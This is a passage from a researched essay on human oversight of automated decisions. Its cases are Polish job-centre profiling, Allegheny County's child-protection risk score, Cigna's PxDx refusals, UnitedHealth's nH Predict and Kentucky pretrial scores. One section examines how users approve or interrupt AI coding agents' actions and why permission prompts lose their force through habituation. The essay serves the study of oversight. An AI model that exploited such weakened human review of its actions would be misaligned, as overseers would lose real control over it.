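The tasks also differed in how far participants could compromise with the AI. Under severe bias, Wilson's participants could accept both of the AI's recommendations, which was enough to give the group it favoured a majority, and still choose the third person themselves. A JRC participant who disagreed with the AI about a pair had to either reject its advice completely or give up their own choice.

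Time limits and pay could also have contributed. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified résumé and received a flat fee, so they had less reason to look for small differences. The JRC's professionals earned more if they chose well, which may have encouraged them to think for themselves. Neither experiment varied the time limit or the payment, so the size of these effects is unknown.

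Wilson's task is closer to the early stages of recruitment, when many applicants look alike and each gets a minute's attention, while the JRC's is closer to a final choice between two people with visibly different strengths. An employer who relied on human review to correct a biased system would therefore take the greater risk at the first stage, where most applicants are rejected and few people see their résumés again.

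## Caseworkers in Poland and Pittsburgh

Staff in public offices usually have a manager and a queue of people waiting, unlike the recruiters and lenders in these experiments. Staff at Polish job centres almost never changed the category that a computer assigned to an unemployed person. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff on a child-protection hotline often departed from a computer's risk score, and they followed high scores less often when a technical fault had inflated them.

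### Three profiles for the unemployed

Poland introduced "profiling" in 2014 at job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. The centres could not afford to help everyone, so before 2014 staff had chosen among broad groups listed in law, such as single parents and the long-term unemployed. Critics found this arbitrary, and the labour ministry promised that a computer would apply the same standards everywhere.

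The software added up points for the answers to 24 questions, with up to 8 points per answer. A higher total meant the ministry considered the person less employable. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstructed the scoring in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* from documents that journalists and campaigners had obtained.

| Total points | Profile | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 22 | I | Mainly job placement, with some other services in justified cases |
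| Over 22, up to 59 | II | The widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| Over 59 | III | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that job centres rarely offered |

Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III got very little help, but they kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, so some may have preferred that profile.

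Eight questions used data from registration. Being 50 or older added 5 points, for example, and being a woman added 1. A clerk asked the remaining questions in an interview and matched each reply to an answer on a list that the unemployed person could not see. People who thought the job centre should find them work got 7 points, while those who thought they had a chance but needed support got none. Someone with 55 points from the other questions would therefore fall into profile II or III depending on which of these two answers the clerk ticked.

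### Why clerks rarely changed a profile

Clerks could change the profiles the software calculated. Unemployed people had no right to appeal against their profiles, so the clerks' review was the main safeguard against a wrong result. Clerks changed only 0.58% of profiles in the early period, according to ministry figures cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

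The clerks evidently knew they had this power, since 49.3% of them had used it at least once. In 2014, each clerk was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, so a rate of 0.58% is little more than one change per caseload.

A clerk who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

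Clerks had very little time. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A justification that took two minutes to write would have lengthened a four-minute interview by half.

The ministry also gave clerks the final say, but it had introduced the software to make their decisions more uniform, and these aims were hard to combine. Its training materials told clerks they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This guidance gave more support to a clerk who suspected cheating than to one who believed the answers and thought the formula had misjudged the person.

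A clerk could also save work by leaving someone in profile III. Some job centres saw people in that profile as rarely as twice a year, and people in profile II as often as once a week. One clerk called it "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of people in profile III. She believed most of them did not want the job centre's help, so she may have seen nothing to correct.

Many clerks had little faith in the system, so the low override rate may not be a sign of automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff were reluctant to override the system even though they were critical of it, and attributed this partly to policy and to the organisation of the work. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch describes, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Compliance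 was also a poor measure of trust among the staff who processed Australia's Robodebt notices.

### What a low override rate implies

A low override rate limits how many errors the staff can have corrected, whatever their reasons. Let $o$ be the share of all outputs that overseers change. As in the formula for final accuracy, $a$ is the share of outputs that are correct, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-override rate. Then

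$$o = (1-a)c + af, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \le \frac{o}{1-a}.$$

The catch rate reaches this limit only if every override corrects an error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 profiles were wrong and clerks changed 10 of the 1,000. Even if all 10 changes were right, the clerks would have corrected only one error in ten. At the more exact rate of 0.58%, they would have corrected fewer than six errors.

The early figure may understate the rate over the system's lifetime, but the share of corrected profiles stayed below 4% from 2014 to 2019. The table shows the highest possible catch rate at each override rate.

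| Share of profiles that were wrong | Clerks change 0.58% | Clerks change 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 100% |
| 5% | 12% | 80% |
| 10% | 6% | 40% |
| 20% | 3% | 20% |

A low override rate is therefore alarming only if the system's errors far outnumber its overseers' changes. The true error rate is unknown, but if fewer than 0.58% of profiles were wrong, the clerks' changes could have corrected all of them.

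Errors were probably common. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) argue that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers misapplied a psychometric model, a statistical method for measuring traits such as attitudes. The designers also adjusted the formula to fit prior assumptions, initially aiming to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. A quota could therefore move a person near a boundary into another profile even if their need for help had not changed.

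### Corrections that left no record

The limit applies only to open overrides. Clerks could also influence the result through the answers they entered. The list of 22 reasons someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. One clerk ticked "too much competition" if she thought employers were rejecting a homeless person for having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if she thought the problem was personal hygiene. Other clerks looked for a listed difficulty, such as poor health, that might accompany homelessness. Some made sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

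Niklas describes similar differences in how clerks used the result. Many treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used its result in a broader assessment or adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. If a clerk chose an answer to obtain a particular profile, the records would show that the clerk had accepted the computer's decision. These choices may have prevented some errors and introduced others.

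Clerks therefore had more influence than the 0.58% suggests, but the ministry could not easily see how they used it. A rule that makes open corrections laborious may encourage people to make hidden ones, which are harder to review and make the formula look more successful than it is.

### How Polish profiling ended

Organisations outside the job centres brought the system to an end. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court and won the release of the scoring rules, which the ministry had refused to publish. The release helped unemployed people understand the system and allowed some to game it. The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination.

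Poland's Human Rights Commissioner brought the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the system in 2018. The main objection was a formal one, that the government had decided which personal data the tool would use when parliament should have done so by statute. The ruling did not depend on whether clerks could review a profile properly in a four-minute interview. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

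### A child-protection score with a fault

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending a social worker to investigate. The worker hears the caller's account and can look up the family's history in a database with hundreds of items. The tool condenses such data into a risk score from 1 to 20.

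*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains how the score works. One statistical model estimates the probability that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the probability of a further call about the child. The software turns both probabilities into scores and displays the highest score for any child in the case. If a case involves one child with scores of 17 and 15, the worker sees 17.

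If any child has a placement score of 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data. This gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a natural experiment, meaning an unplanned comparison, because it would have been unethical to give call workers wrong scores deliberately. They recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the recalculated ones. They excluded cases where staff had no choice, such as when the law required an investigation.

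| Cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All cases with the "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Cases with the label only because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, but recalculated score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the wrong ones. They dealt even better with scores that were too low. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

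The workers did take the tool into account. After its introduction, the share of cases they screened in rose from 58% to 71% among those that should have had the mandatory label according to the recalculated scores. Their overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had limited resources for investigations.

### Spotting an error or using other evidence

Workers could have produced these results without noticing that any score was wrong. A worker who reads about several earlier investigations may take a new call seriously whether the screen shows a score of 8 or 18. The child benefits equally whether or not the worker notices the error. The fault affected the information the tool could use, but workers could still see the correct information in the database. If the database had been wrong, they might have made the same mistake as the tool.

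The recalculated score is a better estimate of risk, but it is still an estimate, so some of the "wrong" labels may have drawn attention to children who were in danger. The recalculation could also have used information that emerged later, for example if the county changed its view of which adult was responsible. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the database fault.

Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators accepted the family for services in more than half of those where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers' concern about the underestimated cases therefore seems justified. But the figures exclude families that nobody investigated, so they don't measure how many endangered children the workers missed.

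In the later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression analysis, which can adjust for other differences between cases. They found a slight tendency towards automation bias where screening out a case required a supervisor's approval, but concluded that workers had overridden the tool appropriately in most cases. This conclusion is more convincing for scores that were too low than for the wrong mandatory labels, because workers had followed 57% of those labels in the earlier analysis.

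The approval rule may have discouraged some corrections, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. When a displayed score was too high but below the top range, workers did not clearly screen out more cases, even though they needed no approval to do so. They did screen out more in the top range, where they often needed approval. Workers may have been cautious because a missed case can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation burdens a family. An overestimate may also be harder to recognise, because the worker must conclude that a family's record is less serious than the score implies.

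### Racial disparities and the tool on its own

Families of different races may have different chances of being investigated, and a tool trained on past cases can reproduce these differences. In Allegheny County, the share of cases screened in for investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children after the tool was introduced. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that the tool had not significantly changed disparities, and found that disparities would have been substantially larger if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

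Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reached a similar conclusion about the tool on its own. After the county sent them an updated dataset, they repeated the quantitative analysis from their earlier paper, and the main findings held. On its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, Allegheny County disputes several points in a 2022 Associated Press article about the tool's effect on racial disparities.

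On this evidence, the workers prevented the tool from widening the racial gap but did not clearly narrow the gap that existed before. The comparison with the tool alone is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide. The result of the comparison also depends on how the researchers turn a score into a decision. A smaller gap does not by itself show better decisions, because workers could narrow it by investigating White families unnecessarily or by overlooking Black children in danger.

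*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that randomised the families for which workers could use an algorithmic tool. The tool reduced both harm to children and racial disparities. When workers had it, their discussions shifted towards topics that complemented its data, which suggests that they spent more time on information the tool could not provide. But the experiment compared decisions with and without the tool, so it does not show how much any particular override helped.

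Allegheny County still had a web page about its tool and the tool's evaluations in August 2026, but call workers may no longer use the tool or may use a different version. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions from its first 17 months, when workers hired before the launch could remember doing the job without a score.

### What could explain the difference

The two override rates are not directly comparable, because the Polish figure of 0.58% covers all profiles, right or wrong, while the Allegheny County figure of 43% covers only wrong mandatory labels. But Allegheny County workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, so the Polish clerks were probably much less willing to depart from the computer's result.

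Access to other information may well explain this. Call workers had the caller's account and the full database, while the tool did not use the call. Polish clerks could question the person in front of them, but they entered most of the software's data themselves. If they misunderstood a reply, they could enter the same mistake into the software. They also had little chance to find out more in four or five minutes.

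De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that having time to inspect the data helped the call workers, but they did not measure how long each decision took, so it is impossible to say how much more time the Polish clerks would have needed to do as well. More time would not have removed the clerks' fear of supervisors.

Staff authority in the two offices is hard to compare. Both let staff depart from the computer but made this more difficult in some cases. A call worker needed approval only to screen out a case with the mandatory label, and could treat any other score as one piece of evidence. A Polish clerk had to justify every change, and each one remained visible to the ministry. The number of overrides in Allegheny County shows that people will disagree with a computer even when they need permission. Asking a supervisor about one serious case may be easier than leaving a written record that someone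 could later use against the clerk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also point to training, because the call workers had learned to make decisions without a score. Bainbridge's warning about later generations of operators applies to their successors. But many Polish clerks had also assessed unemployed people without the software before 2014, so such experience cannot be enough on its own. It may have mattered more in Allegheny County, where staff had the time and records to use it.

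The call workers also saw only a number, with no explanation and none of the data behind it. This might have made the fault harder to find, but it may also have helped by sending them back to the original records. If they had seen a neat summary of the wrong data, they could have stopped looking. The Polish software produced a category that directly determined which help a person could get, so a caseworker who accepted it had completed the task.

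Office culture probably mattered too. AlgorithmWatch reports that Polish job centres used the same software in very different ways depending on the local organisation. The law and the formula were the same everywhere, so neither can explain those differences. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sets out a framework for studying oversight in welfare offices, with organisation as one of four groups of factors, along with policy, professionalism and technology.

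The two cases differed in information, time, authority, the form of the output and the seriousness of the decision all at once, so they cannot show which difference was decisive. Polish clerks might have made many more changes if nobody had recorded them, but they might still have been too busy. With half the time, the call workers might have followed more wrong scores, or they might have worked just as well from the caller's account.

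An employer could separate some of these causes without giving anyone a false score. For example, a ministry could choose half its job centres at random and let their clerks change a profile without a written justification, while keeping caseloads and software the same. It could give clerks in another random group ten more minutes per interview. Independent assessors would then have to review a sample of accepted and changed profiles in each group to estimate how often clerks correct wrong profiles and how often they override correct ones.

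## Reviewing at high volume: insurance claims and AI agents

Polish job-centre clerks had about five minutes for each interview. At Cigna, a large US health insurer, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused under one review system, according to company documents. People who let an AI agent work on their computer also make many quick decisions, because the agent may ask for permission many times in a single session. At such speeds, a review can fail even without cognitive bias, because the reviewer has no time to look at the evidence.

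### How PxDx works

American insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Many states require one of the insurer's own doctors, called a medical director, to review the claim first. ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum, reports that refusing a claim typically involved a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so it was often cheaper for Cigna to pay the claim.

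Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", made it much cheaper for the insurer to refuse claims. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justify each one. After a patient has had a test, software compares the billing code for the test with the code for the diagnosis. If the list contains that combination, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, who can refuse it as medically unnecessary. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

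A 2014 Cigna presentation shows why the cost of review mattered. The company was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If each refusal had cost $200 to process, Cigna would have lost money.

The older form of review therefore protected patients even when doctors overruled no refusals, because it made refusing small claims unprofitable. PxDx kept the doctor's signature but removed most of the cost of review. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that requiring doctors to review each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and mean hiring many more.

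### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

The documents that ProPublica obtained show that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. The table compares this with slower reviews, assuming that a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Average time per claim | Total time for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
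|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 78 |

The average review time leaves room for only a few careful reviews. Even if the doctors had spent no time on most claims, they could have given five minutes each to only 0.4% of them, or 1,200 out of 300,000. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed and more than 10,000 hours at five minutes a claim.

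Automation bias is a poor explanation for such reviews, because looking for contrary evidence would have taken the doctors an unreasonable effort. A doctor could presumably have opened one file, but not 121,000 in two months. The way Cigna arranged the work is a more likely cause. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. In the flight experiments, accountability for accuracy reduced errors, but accountability for speed did not.

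Five minutes is only an illustration, and a doctor might need much less to check a simple mismatch. If experts have already decided, in drawing up the list, that a vitamin D test is useful only for certain diagnoses, a second doctor who reads each bill may add nothing. That is reasonable where the codes contain everything that matters, but two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims routed for refusal lacked even the patient's race and gender. If the list supplies the medical judgement, Cigna should also have tested it, for example by having doctors read the full files for a random sample of refusals. Signing every claim does not test the list, and it gives patients the impression that a doctor has considered their case.

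### Why few appeals do not show few errors

Patients can appeal against refusals, which could catch mistakes that the medical director missed. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. For 300,000 refusals, that would be 15,000 appeals. If 30,000 of those refusals were wrong, appeals could correct at most half of them, even if every appeal were against a wrong refusal. The real number of errors is unknown, because nobody has published a review of a random sample of refusals.

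The patient in ProPublica's main example, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor. He had persistent bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records did not show an earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer then found that the test was medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

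The independent reviewer's judgement is better evidence that the refusal was wrong than the positive result is, since a test can be unjustified when a doctor orders it and still find something. The first appeal also shows that more time may not be enough, because a second doctor looked at the case individually and still applied a rule that made little sense for this patient.

### Cigna's reply

In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It says that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, for example. Cigna argues that the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. It adds that most patients who used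 a doctor in its network should not receive a bill, and that a doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code.

These points limit the harm a wrong refusal can do, but they do not show whether the doctors' reviews are effective. The 94% are claims that no person needs to review. If that share also applied in early 2022, 300,000 refusals would correspond to about five million claims, and the whole process could be very accurate even if every doctor's review were worthless. Human oversight matters for the other 6%. Cigna says that medical directors review claims when the codes do not match, but Muney, its former executive, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them.

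Cigna also disputes the word "algorithm". It describes PxDx as software that matches codes (Cigna, 2023), and it again denied that PxDx is an algorithm in its formal answer to a lawsuit (Cigna, 2025). In the same answer, it admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The label makes little difference to human oversight, because a doctor who signs the result without reading the file has not checked it.

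Cigna also says that PxDx is largely based on the processes of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. According to ProPublica, however, Medicare's system automatically stops payment for wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. If so, the comparison applies to the software but not to the medical judgement for which Cigna needs a doctor.

### What the court has decided

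Six patients sued Cigna in California, and Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case. It used ProPublica's wording of Muney's views to describe PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims it had a right to deny. It also argued that medical directors did make the decisions, because the patients themselves said that doctors used the system to refuse claims.

The judge rejected this argument in March 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to the patients, their insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. The judge held that Cigna could not reasonably read this promise as allowing an algorithm to decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request, as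 the patients alleged, cannot even provide oversight.

At this stage of a case, a court assumes that the patients' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The judge therefore did not find that Cigna's doctors had spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. He did make a finding about three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna submitted a sworn statement that PxDx had not processed their claims, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients in such lawsuits often struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim.

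The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving complaints were about how Cigna had reached its decisions. A patient can therefore have a case about the missing review without showing that a proper review would have changed the decision, which fits the view that people may have a claim to a hearing whatever its result.

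By August 2026, two named patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients' lawyers to ask the court to let them represent everyone whose claims PxDx had refused. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Neither case has reached a judgment, so the 1.2-second figure still comes only from company documents that journalists have seen, and Cigna has not explained it in public.

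### Targets for staying close to a prediction

PxDx left the doctors almost no time. The people who used another tool, nH Predict, could talk to patients and read their records but reportedly had to stay close to its predictions. nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, which is owned by UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the country's largest health insurer. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with earlier patients and predicts how many days of care the person will need, for instance in a nursing home. UnitedHealth used it for patients in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare cover.

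Casey Ross and Bob Herman (2023) reported in STAT, a health news outlet, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Predictions about a frail person's recovery are unlikely to be that exact, so a target this narrow would leave staff hardly any room to act on what they learned about the patient.

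The target would be less strict if it applied to the average of all an employee's patients, since a long stay could then balance a short one. But an employee who gave one patient four extra days would be under pressure to cut four days from the care of others, including some whose predictions were right. Employees could meet the target only if their overrides cancelled out, but a system that underestimates everyone's needs requires corrections in one direction.

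UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what kind of help a patient may need, and said the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Even if this is true of the formal decision, which a doctor makes, the prediction could still have a great deal of influence. If the staff who prepare a case have a target tied to the prediction, the doctor may receive a recommendation that already follows it.

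Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023, alleging that 90% of the tool's refusals were wrong because patients won about nine in ten appeals. That success rate does not establish the error rate for all refusals, because by the families' own account only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. It shows that many refusals were overturned on review, but it is weak evidence about the refusals that nobody challenged.

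*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of its review. These figures come from the insurer's own data, so they are stronger evidence than the allegations in the lawsuit. However, they cover requests for advance approval, whereas the reported staff targets concerned how long patients stayed. They therefore cannot show how much of the increase, if any, came from nH Predict.

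In February 2025, the court in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. As in the Cigna case, the insurer's documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not decide whether they had done so. In January 2026, the families' lawyers were still asking the court to order UnitedHealth to disclose more evidence.

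### Laws that require a doctor to look at the individual

Several states have responded with laws on medical review. California already allowed only a competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, adds that an AI system or algorithm may not refuse care on those grounds. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A Texas law passed in 2025 bars reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, wholly or in part.

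Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, most directly addresses the conduct alleged against Cigna. It requires a medical director to personally review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds would find it very hard to argue that they had complied.

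A doctor who spends 30 seconds on each claim may or may not comply with the laws, depending on what the claim contains. The laws describe what the doctor must consider but let the insurer decide how many cases the doctor gets. To check compliance, a regulator would need the caseloads, the time spent on each file, and a sample of refusals for other doctors to review. Without these, the insurer could replace a batch signature with quick individual ones.

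The laws may also change decisions by making refusals expensive again. In the Cigna case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California reasoned that requiring professional review probably leads insurers to pay more claims. The court used this to explain why the older Californian rule regulates insurance, an area federal law leaves to the states. Some of the extra payments would go to patients who should have had them, and others would pay for tests of little use. Everyone who pays premiums would share that cost.

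State laws also leave out many people. They generally do not apply to coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their staff's medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to process claims. Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

### People who approve the actions of AI agents

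An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. Programmers use agents to write and test software. By default, many agents ask for approval before an action that could do damage, such as running a command or changing a file. The user then oversees the agent and can approve the action, reject it or give new instructions.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. The company worries that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. That is plausible, but the 93%, like any agreement rate, does not show whether users rejected the right requests.

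*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic also published in 2026, reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The figures are consistent with that but have other possible explanations. People still using the agent after hundreds of sessions may have trusted it more from the beginning, while those who distrusted it gave up. Experienced users may set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. A turn without approval requests can also contain many more actions, so there is more to interrupt. Users also interrupt to add something they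 forgot to mention, so an interruption may not be a correction.

### Why repeated approval wears out

People react less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. Anderson, Vance and colleagues observed it with computer security warnings in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Brain scans showed a large drop in visual processing the second time people saw the same warning. Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline. Unlike these warnings, an AI agent's requests for approval change in content each time, but the box and the button stay the same, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

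Approving quickly can also be sensible. Suppose that one request in 1,000 would do harm and that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. The user then reads for about five and a half hours to find one harmful request. Skipping the reading saves time if the harm would take an hour to repair, but the reading is well worth the time if the agent could delete a customer database. Users often approve trivial and serious requests with the same button, so a habit they form on the trivial ones carries over to the serious ones.

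Even an attentive user may not be able to judge the request. Someone who approves an agent's work has to reconstruct from the result the reasons that a program's writer would already know. A request may show a single command whose danger depends on a file the agent changed ten minutes earlier. Bainbridge described the same difficulty for operators who must take over a process they have not been controlling. As with the emissions tables, being more suspicious would not give the user the missing knowledge. Writing an alternative also takes extra work, which gives the user another reason to accept.

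### Watching and interrupting

If people approve almost everything, asking them less often might improve oversight. A user who doesn't have to answer 100 requests can follow the general direction of the work and stop the agent when it misunderstands the task. They may also notice mistakes in the overall plan that are not visible in any single command. Anthropic argues on these grounds that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

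Users who turn off the requests and watch the agent instead lose a reminder to check. They have to notice problems unprompted, which the students in the flight experiments found hard. The remaining errors are omission errors, which become more likely when users do something else while the agent works, as many presumably want to.

The choice also depends on whether an action can be undone. A programmer who notices a bad edit later can restore the old file, but nobody can interrupt an email or payment that the agent has already sent. It would therefore make sense for the agent to ask for approval before the few actions that are hard to reverse and let the user watch the others. Users would see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve attention. Anthropic's figures do not test this arrangement, because they measure how often people approved or interrupted actions, not how many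 errors got through.

### Who sets the pace

A programmer approving a request and a Cigna doctor with tens of thousands of refusals to sign may both click within a second, but they need different remedies. The programmer usually could have taken a minute, so better-timed requests could help without changing the job. They would do little for the doctor, who could spend a minute on only a tiny fraction of the refusals. The doctor needs fewer cases or more colleagues, and an employer that does not measure speed alone.

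Mistakes also affect different people in the two settings. A programmer who approves a bad command often has to repair the damage, so they have a reason to learn from it. When a medical director wrongly refuses a claim, the patient or the treating doctor loses the money, and the medical director may never hear about it. If appeals were as rare as Cigna expected, most of these errors would produce no feedback.

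This contrast holds best for people who use agents on their own projects. A company can give its programmers deadlines they can meet only by approving everything, or make one person responsible for several agents at once. The employer then sets their pace too, although the software still lets them stop and read.

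## Judges and pretrial risk scores

Many American courts give judges a risk score when the judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. These judges are freer to disagree with a computer than Cigna's doctors or Poland's clerks are, because no manager sets the judges' pace or questions their overrides. They often depart from the recommendation that comes with the score, and several studies have tested whether this improves their decisions.

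### From a score to a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge can release the person on a promise to return, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money bail or order detention. Money bail is a sum the person must post to leave jail, so people who cannot pay stay there even though no court has convicted them. A pretrial risk score predicts whether the person, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. Researchers call either outcome misconduct.

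One common tool, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine factors, such as earlier convictions, and does not use race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes/no warning about violent crime. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local courts, prosecutors and public defenders then choose what to recommend for each combination of scores. The recommendation therefore depends on both the predicted risk and how much risk these officials are willing to accept, so two counties can recommend opposite decisions for the same person even when they agree on the risk.

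### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

In 2011, Kentucky used its own tool, which gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. A court employee described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided within a few minutes. Judges could choose whether to consider the risk level until June 2011, when a new law required them to consider it and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk.

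Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, shows how far this was from existing practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. To match what judges already did, the state would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. Judges who trusted the score completely could still disagree with the legislature about how much risk to accept, so frequent overrides were to be expected. Overriding was also easy, because a judge only had to give the court employee a reason as short as "flight risk".

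Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, examined the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson found that judges were returning to their old habits. The law changed actual releases much less than bail decisions, presumably because many people who no longer had to post money would have been able to pay. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac conclude that risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

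### How a recommendation can shift blame

A recommendation could change a judge's decision by providing information about the defendant. Albright proposes that it could also do so by changing how much blame the judge bears if the decision turns out badly.

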